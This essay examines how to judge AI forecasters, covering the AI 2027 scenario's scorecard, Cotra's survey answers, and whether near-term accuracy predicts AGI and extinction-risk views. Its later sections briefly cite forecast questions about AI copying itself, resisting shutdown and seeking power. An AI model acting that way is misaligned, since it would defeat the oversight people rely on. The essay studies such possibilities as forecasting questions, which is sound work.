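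The grouping matters because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors preferred the category average because they consider computing power less informative than direct measures of what AI can do. Their reason is sensible, but the choice shows how much a grade can depend on a decision made after the results are known.

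Individual predictions varied widely:

- The best score on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark, was supposed to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 and reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- The scenario had a leading company worth $500 billion in June, and OpenAI reached that valuation in October.
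- METR's time horizon for 80% success grew at 66% of the pace shown on the graph the authors had published, but at 104% of the pace of a corrected version.

The last two figures differ because the original graph contained an error. The corrected curve may better reflect what the model implied, but the published curve was the forecast made in advance.

The authors use the grade to adjust their dates. The scenario's takeoff runs from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or from about December 2027 to July 2029. At 84%, it would run from May 2027 to July 2028, and at 58%, from April 2028 to January 2030. The authors also expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moves their adjusted estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

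This adjustment assumes that the scenario has the right events in the right order and is wrong only about their speed. A year of results can't confirm this, because the most important events have not happened yet. The authors also graded most of the qualitative predictions as on schedule, but acknowledged that some had been easy. Their description of how companies train AI to follow written principles, for example, was already true when they published it. They had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but later judged the lead to be two months at most.

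The grade measures the scenario against reality but not against other forecasts. On revenue, the scenario clearly beat the AI Digest panel, whose median forecast for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together was lower than the scenario's figure for OpenAI alone, though the panel answered a few months earlier and started from an outdated figure. Both forecast higher scores on SWE-bench Verified than were achieved. Kokotajlo also did well in the survey itself. His record, which includes both a scenario and survey answers, is therefore better than most, but many of his forecasts concern the same few companies over the same year.

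### Forecasts with numbers attached

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, answered the same survey on 13 December 2024 and later compared her answers with the results. She had been too optimistic about almost every benchmark, except FrontierMath, where scores jumped with o3 about a week after she answered. She was far too cautious about revenue, predicting $17 billion for the three companies when the result was $30.5 billion.

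Part of the revenue error came from the survey's outdated starting figure. Her forecast implied 3.8-fold growth, which would have given about $24 billion from the correct starting figure. She noted that her errors went against the common belief that forecasters underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate AI's practical value. She thought she had made the usual mistakes in earlier years but could not be sure, because she had not written down clear predictions.

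Her forecasts for the end of 2026 include ranges:

| Quantity | Median | 20th to 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $110 billion | $60 billion to $300 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the most important problem | 2% | 1% to 7% |

She also predicted a top score of 169 on Epoch's capabilities index, where the top score was 167 in September. She mistakenly described her revenue forecast as roughly a fivefold increase, when it is only 3.6 times the 2025 figure. Anyone grading her at the end of the year should use the revenue figure she gave, not the multiple.

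The most useful predictions on her list are about five tasks that AI would probably be able to do by the end of 2026, including organising a child's birthday party, and five harder ones that it probably would not, including organising a wedding for 100 guests. She was about 80% confident in each. General optimism about AI would help a forecaster only with the first five and general pessimism only with the second, so doing well on both requires some idea of which tasks AI will be able to do by then.

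Ten predictions are still very few. If her confidence is exactly right and the tasks are independent, she will get three or fewer of the first five right about 26% of the time. We will learn even less from her more extreme forecasts. She gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026 and a 0.5% chance of an unrecoverable loss of control. If neither happens, she will score only slightly worse than someone who said both were impossible.

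Sceptics have made scorable forecasts too. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt asked his doctoral student Alexander Wei to predict progress on the MATH benchmark. Wei expected a score of 30% by July 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic. Minerva passed that score three years early. Wei later worked on the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and mentioned his old forecast when he announced the result. He was badly wrong about a subject in which he became a leading expert, so technical ability does not guarantee good forecasting. But one forecast cannot show that sceptics in general do worse, and other forecasters were too optimistic about benchmarks in 2025.

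### Success by chance among many forecasters

So many people forecast when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) that somebody was bound to be right. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* records one person's wager. Another commentator said in 2023 that gold by 2027 was more than 70% likely.

An example shows how much this should reduce our trust. Suppose 1,000 people comment publicly on AI, and each makes three bold predictions. Ten of them have real insight, and each of their predictions has a 50% chance of coming true. The other 990 have none, and each of theirs has a 10% chance. If the predictions are independent, the expected numbers with a perfect record are

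- 10 × 0.5³ = 1.25 people with insight;
- 990 × 0.1³ = 0.99 people without it.

Someone with three bold successes and no failures is therefore about 56% likely to have insight, up from 1% before the predictions. That record is strong evidence, but it still leaves about a 44% chance that the person has no special insight. Their next bold prediction has about a 32% chance of coming true, which is well above the 10% for an ordinary commentator but well below what three successes in a row would suggest.

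The calculation also assumes that we know every prediction each person made. If each person makes ten bold predictions and others remember only the successes, about 7% of those without insight will have at least three successes. That is roughly 70 people, compared with nine or ten who have insight. Critics who collect only a person's failures create the same problem in reverse, as Garfinkel recognised.

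Predictions about AI are also strongly correlated, so unexpectedly fast progress makes every optimist look like a good forecaster. To tell which optimists understood what was happening, we would need questions on which they disagreed, such as which tasks AI would master last or whether language models or formal proof systems would win the Math Olympiad medal.

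## Whether near-term accuracy carries over to AGI and its risks

A forecaster who answered every question about benchmarks and products correctly could still be wrong about AGI. Her record helps us choose between views of AGI only if the same skill works on questions that take years or decades to resolve.

### AGI as a separate invention

Rob Bensinger doubted that accuracy about near-term AI carries over to AGI, because he saw advances in narrow AI as largely unconnected with one another and with AGI. He reasoned that an invention starts to work at a particular time, and that systems like GPT-3 and AlphaGo weren't early versions of AGI. He said this view didn't come from any secret knowledge of how to build AGI. He thought AGI might be far more capable than people when it arrives, much as the first aeroplanes could carry more than any bird. Someone who holds this view has no reason to expect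 anything unusual from narrow AI before then, and Bensinger asked his critics what predictions about narrow AI they thought he should make.

Progress since 2022 has weakened the first step of this argument. A few of a model's benchmark scores now predict most of the others, because the same general language models take exams, write programs and solve mathematics problems. Someone who correctly forecast four of those results had a good chance of getting the fifth right. The second step is harder to test, because whatever drives today's scores may have little to do with what models still lack to be AGI.

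A simple model shows how much depends on this second step. Let *c* be the probability that whichever of two people forecasts benchmarks better also forecasts AGI better. Otherwise, the benchmark record is irrelevant and each is equally likely to be the better guide to AGI. If the record makes us confident to degree *p* that the first person is better at benchmarks, the chance that she is also the better guide to AGI is

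*cp* + (1 − *c*)/2.

| Probability that skill carries over (*c*) | Chance she is better on AGI, if her record gives odds of 10 to 1 | The same, if her record leaves no doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54% | 55% |
| 50% | 70% | 75% |
| 90% | 87% | 95% |

In the top row, a perfect record on benchmarks gives an answer barely higher than a good record does, and the answer cannot exceed 55% however many benchmark questions are added. Bensinger and Paul Christiano could therefore agree completely about someone's record and still disagree about how far to trust that person on AGI.

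Bensinger said an outstanding record would change his mind. Such a record would raise *c* itself, because whoever had it might understand something deep about intelligence that also applies to AGI. Bensinger saw no sign that Christiano claimed such an insight.

### Calling the end point

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, defend a different version of the argument, which distinguishes easy calls about the future from hard ones. They think it is fairly easy to predict that someone will eventually build a thing that is physically possible and that people want, but much harder to predict when or by what route. Similarly, anyone can predict that a leading chess program will beat a beginner, even though nobody can predict the moves. If this is right, a forecaster could be wrong about every benchmark and still be right about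 where AI is heading.

The distinction is sound, and some evidence suggests that it applies to AI. In the spring of 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues questioned 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, as reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The two groups came close to agreeing about the end point, since both thought it very likely that AI would exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100 (medians of 88% and 90%). But their median answers for the year in which AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future were about four centuries apart, at 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics.

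They also gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, that AI would cause at least one of several terrible outcomes in the next thousand years, ranging from a very large fall in human well-being to extinction. Both figures are well below the near-certainty that Yudkowsky and Soares assign to extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. If this outcome were easy to predict, people who have studied the arguments for weeks would probably agree more, unless many of them have made a serious mistake.

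We are confident that a strong chess program will beat a weaker player because such programs have already beaten many thousands of them. We have no comparable record for superintelligence, so readers have to judge whether Yudkowsky and Soares can tell an easy prediction from a hard one. Predictions that someone will eventually do something don't help much, because without a deadline they can never turn out false. Yudkowsky's early warning about nanotechnology did have a rough date and was wrong, but one wrong prediction is only weak evidence.

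### What Christiano's view puts at risk

Christiano replied that his view of AGI rests on beliefs that also apply to ordinary technology. He expected nearly all profits from AI to come from areas that had been almost as profitable in recent years. He would not be very surprised if an industry spent $1 billion a year on research and then went from no profit to $1 billion a year, but he would be surprised if someone spent $1 billion and soon earned $100 billion a year. He found the idea of a $100 million project taking over the world even stranger. His prediction of a gradual takeoff applies the same reasoning to AGI, so a hundredfold jump in any large industry would count against it.

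Christiano thought that if Yudkowsky's view had no such consequences, this was "an important asymmetry" between them. One commenter who shared Yudkowsky's outlook agreed that the situation was probably asymmetrical, but didn't think this made Yudkowsky wrong.

A view that predicts nothing unusual before AGI gets no support from AlphaGo or GPT-3, but uneventful years don't count against it either. Readers therefore have to judge Yudkowsky's case entirely on its arguments.

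Christiano also assumes part of what he needs to prove. Steady growth in solar power or machine translation is evidence about AGI only if AGI will follow the same economics, which Yudkowsky denies. Christiano's near-term successes could therefore show that he understands ordinary technology well without showing that AGI will follow the same pattern.

### Accuracy and beliefs about risk

Researchers can check for transfer more directly by asking whether accurate near-term forecasters share a view of the long term. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with its 2022 tournament, in which 169 people also estimated the risk of various catastrophes by 2100. It divided them into four groups by accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared the groups' risk estimates. The correlations between accuracy and the long-term risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.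 The institute concluded that short-term accuracy so far gives limited evidence about whose long-term estimates are most credible.

A sample of this size can miss a weak relationship. With 169 people, chance alone will produce correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction 95% of the time. Noise in the accuracy scores hides even more:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

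Reliability here is the correlation we would expect between the same people's accuracy on two comparable sets of questions. If it were 0.3, a true correlation of 0.25 between skill and beliefs about risk would appear as 0.14, and the researchers would probably report no significant relationship. The tournament's reliability may well have been low, because accuracy was measured on only 38 questions and many of them were related.

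Many of the questions were not about AI, so a person's overall score is only weak evidence of how well they forecast AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also reports that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. The specialists forecast the four AI results more accurately, which taken alone could suggest that the more worried group forecasts better, though a single advance in language models may explain all four results.

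A more basic problem with using these correlations to test transfer is that they can't show whether accurate people are closer to the truth, because nobody knows the true risk. They only show whether accurate people tend to give higher or lower estimates. If skill did carry over and the truth lay near the middle of the group's estimates, the best forecasters would cluster there and the correlation would still be zero. It would be better evidence of transfer if the most accurate quarter of participants disagreed less with one another about the risk than the least accurate quarter did.

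More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, and the institute plans to use them to compare accuracy over three years with accuracy over five to eight. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The experts will gain 3.2 bits on the superforecasters if he has, but the superforecasters will gain only about an eighth of a bit if he hasn't, which would be little evidence about which group forecasts better.

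### Accuracy and AGI dates

The AI Digest survey allows a similar comparison for AGI. It asked respondents when they expected machines to outperform people at every task and do so more cheaply. Epoch AI compared the benchmark forecasts of those who expected this by 2030 with those of respondents who expected it later. The second group was very slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

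Epoch's explanation is that people can agree about benchmarks but disagree about what the scores mean. Someone may expect AGI late because she expects scores to rise slowly, or because she thinks that even very high scores will leave AI far from doing most people's jobs. A year of benchmark results can't settle the second kind of disagreement, which is about how much benchmarks matter. Epoch cites two well-known forecasters who disagree in this way. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, then had a median date for AGI of about 2031. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is several decades away.

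This can't be the whole explanation, because respondents who expected AGI by 2030 also tended to forecast higher scores. The likely reason they gained no advantage is that the panel's median forecast was too low on Cybench and too high on SWE-bench Verified, so higher forecasts helped on one benchmark and hurt on the other.

The survey also included few real sceptics. Half the respondents expected these machines by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so about four-fifths of the "later" group expected them in the 2030s. The result comes from comparing people whose dates differ by perhaps ten years, so we can learn almost nothing from it about people who expect AGI in 2060 or never.

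Forecasters would need questions about what AI is useful for to separate Lifland's view from Erdil's. Epoch quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch thinks the survey largely supports this, with the large exception of AI companies' revenue, which is a measure of usefulness and grew faster than even this unusually bullish panel expected.

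### Forecasts over ten years and more

All of these comparisons use outcomes that arrived within about three years. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence about forecasts of ten years or longer. He found several large collections of forecasts and commissioned a new study, but concluded that he could learn little from any of them. Forecasters had rarely given probabilities, and there was usually no way to compare their forecasts with a simple baseline. Many forecasts were too vague to score. For example, one from 1964 was that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is unclear whether a program that did well on IQ tests and could do nothing else would count.

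Muehlhauser thought Philip Tetlock's research came closest to what he needed, but it mostly covered short periods. Most questions in the tournaments that made superforecasters famous resolved in one to six months. In Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, accuracy fell towards chance over about five years. Muehlhauser checked the scores and found a smaller drop than he had assumed, although people often cite the drop as proof that long-range forecasting is impossible.

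Tetlock had also collected some much longer-range forecasts, which he could not score until 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) describes how he asked specialists and other well-informed people in 1988 and 1997 which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which countries' borders would change. He chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave the forecasters a fair chance.

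Of the 42 nuclear questions, one had come true after five years, four after 10 and five after 25. A forecast of "no change" on every question would have scored 0.02, 0.10 and 0.12 on the version of the Brier score that gives a 50% forecast 0.25. The nuclear specialists beat that forecast by wide margins over 10 and 25 years. They averaged 0.034 over all three periods, and the generalists averaged 0.057. On borders, the specialists scored 0.097 and the generalists 0.092, so expertise made no real difference there.

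Error grew with the length of the forecast on both subjects, but 2.5 times faster for borders. Some increase was unavoidable, because more events happen in 25 years than in five, and even an ideal forecaster scores worse on uncertain questions than on near-certain ones. A follow-up paper, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, uses a measure less affected by this. It is the probability that a forecaster gave a higher chance to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen event that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5. For nuclear weapons over 25 years, the specialists reached 0.97 and the generalists 0.89, and the specialists' advantage grew with the length of the forecast.

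This is the best evidence that a short-term advantage can last for decades. The specialists in nuclear weapons programmes knew something that still mattered 25 years later. They also overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons less than the generalists did, although the researchers had expected specialists to exaggerate the importance of their own subject. Critics often suspect AI researchers of exaggerating in the same way.

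The study is very small, however. Thirteen people took part in 1988, including four nuclear specialists, and 34 took part in 1997, including 11 specialists. Most of them spent about an hour on the nuclear questions, and 65% of all answers were zero. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea openly became nuclear powers. The researchers found that the specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. The follow-up paper suggests that the high scores came partly from easy questions and partly from unusually good forecasters.

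The forecasters were also answering the same question, whether a given country would get nuclear weapons, over different periods. Going from benchmarks to AGI changes the question as well as the period. A closer parallel would be to score people's forecasts of how many reactors each country would build, then see whether the most accurate forecasters also predicted which countries would test a weapon.

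### Habits that suit short questions

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster with the group Samotsvety, suspects that practice on short-term questions may make people worse at long-term ones. "Things will change more slowly than you think" is good advice for a six-month forecast, but Sempere points out that people may absorb the rule without knowing where it came from and then apply it to the next 30 years. They can't easily correct the mistake, because such a forecast takes 30 years to check.

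Tetlock's nuclear questions show how near-term accuracy could fail to carry over. Someone who always predicted "no change" would have been wrong on one of 42 questions after five years, which would have looked excellent. After ten years they would have been wrong on four and well behind the specialists. A rare catastrophe is an extreme case, because people who dismiss it have the better record until it happens.

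Forecasting "no change" had a similar advantage in the 2022 tournament, since individual participants failed to outscore it. If this had favoured people who generally expect little change, the most accurate participants should have given lower estimates of long-term risk. The near-zero correlations between accuracy and risk estimates suggest that the effect was weak, or that it was cancelled out by the AI questions, on which expecting little change was a bad strategy.

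Good forecasters also disagree about AI, so what we conclude from trusting them depends on which ones we choose. According to Sempere, Samotsvety expects AI to transform the world more than the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did, though both groups had strong records on other subjects.

Sempere adds that the most important questions create further problems for forecasting. A prize for predicting that AI will bring unimaginable wealth is worth least if the prediction comes true, so forecasters have a reason to predict that it won't. If a high forecast of danger frightens governments into acting, they may avert the danger and make the forecast look wrong. Researchers can instead ask forecasters what another panel will believe in a year, but this only tests whether they can predict opinions.

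Sempere also suspects that AI may develop in a way nobody is considering, so that even careful forecasters could miss it. He notes that observers in general, including those at Yudkowsky's own institute, failed to foresee the rise of large language models. He still thinks forecasting does reasonably well compared with alternatives such as theoretical arguments and deferring to prominent intellectuals. He warns that scenario planning could be worse, since it may assume even more about how events will unfold.

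Dan Luu reviewed old predictions and found that the relatively accurate futurists had deep knowledge of their subjects and tended to learn from their past errors. Those who applied one big idea to everything generally did badly, even when the idea was correct. Luu selected and graded the predictions himself, but his findings, like Tetlock's nuclear results, suggest that over long periods, knowledge of a subject helps more than general forecasting skill.

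### Events that happen only once

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further than Sempere, arguing in their 2024 essay *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* that nobody can measure skill at forecasting unique or very rare events. Forecasters earn their records on questions that resemble many earlier ones, such as whether a government will fall. Human extinction by AI has no such history, so in their view a good record on other questions is no reason to trust someone's estimate of it.

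If there is no AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, that will be only weak evidence for the sceptics over the worried group in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues. The worried group's final median probability of such a catastrophe was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, which leaves 80% and 99.88% for no catastrophe. The sceptics' figure is about 1.25 times as high, a difference worth a third of a bit, which would move even odds only to five to four in their favour. This would be weaker evidence than Yudkowsky's win in the Math Olympiad bet.

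One reply is that every event is unique if we describe it in enough detail. Pakistan's first nuclear test happened only once, but Tetlock could score forecasts of it alongside forecasts for other countries. Forecasters can also divide a catastrophe into steps, and we can measure how well they predict the ones we observe earlier, such as AI systems learning to copy themselves or resist being shut down.

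This reply answers the broadest form of the argument, but someone still has to judge how likely the observed steps are to lead to the final one, and nobody can score that judgement in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to be right about this, but their objection applies equally to low estimates. No forecasting record supports the sceptics' 0.12% any more than the worried group's 20%, so people who reject the higher figure on these grounds can't use the lower one instead.

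### The search for questions that would change both sides' minds

If a good record doesn't show whom to trust about AGI, researchers can ask each side which near-term events would change its mind. In the 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters argued for four months without either group persuading the other much, according to Karger and colleagues. The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people for eight weeks for the study by Rosenberg and colleagues. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The worried participants were all specialists. The institute found them through the staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the wider effective altruism community.

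The participants looked for cruxes, which in this study meant questions, usually resolving by 2030, that would change people's estimates of existential risk the most. Each person estimated how likely an event was and what they would believe if it did or didn't happen. The researchers give a worked example of a useful crux. A worried person puts the risk at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance. If it happens, she will lower her estimate to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, she will raise it to 29.7%. The average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is

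0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%,

which is her original estimate. A consistent person can't expect an event to move her in a particular direction, so the value of a crux lies in how far apart the two possible answers are.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A clear demonstration would make the sceptics more worried, because they distrusted theoretical arguments but would respond to evidence. If years passed without one, the worried group would become somewhat less worried. For a typical pair of participants, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

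At that rate, it would take about 13 equally good and independent cruxes to halve the gap. The researchers acknowledge that their questions are probably not independent. For example, if METR finds signs that AI seeks power, it is more likely that AI can write and deploy other AI systems by itself. The researchers didn't know how strongly the answers were related, so they couldn't estimate how much all of them together would change anyone's view.

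Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were not strong cruxes for either group. The worried group cared more about progress in making AI safe, and the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and signs that AI was seeking power. This supports Bensinger's view that benchmark forecasts have little value, at least for arguments about extinction. His view applies less well to arguments about how suddenly AGI will arrive. Christiano, for example, had expected that if an AI won a gold medal at the Math Olympiad, he would think a sudden takeoff considerably more likely.

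The participants changed their minds very little during the project. The sceptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap.

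Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of others. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics' assumption resembles the habit that Sempere warns about. It usually works for questions about the near future, and most of the sceptics had earned their reputations on those. The worried group came largely from a community in which fear of AI is common.

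Most of the study's questions will resolve in 2030, which will show whose short-range forecasts were better. The researchers leave open how much that should affect trust in the two groups' estimates for 2100. They also suggest studying whether people who trust long theoretical arguments forecast better or worse than people who don't. Other researchers could test this without waiting for AGI, on subjects where outcomes are already coming in.
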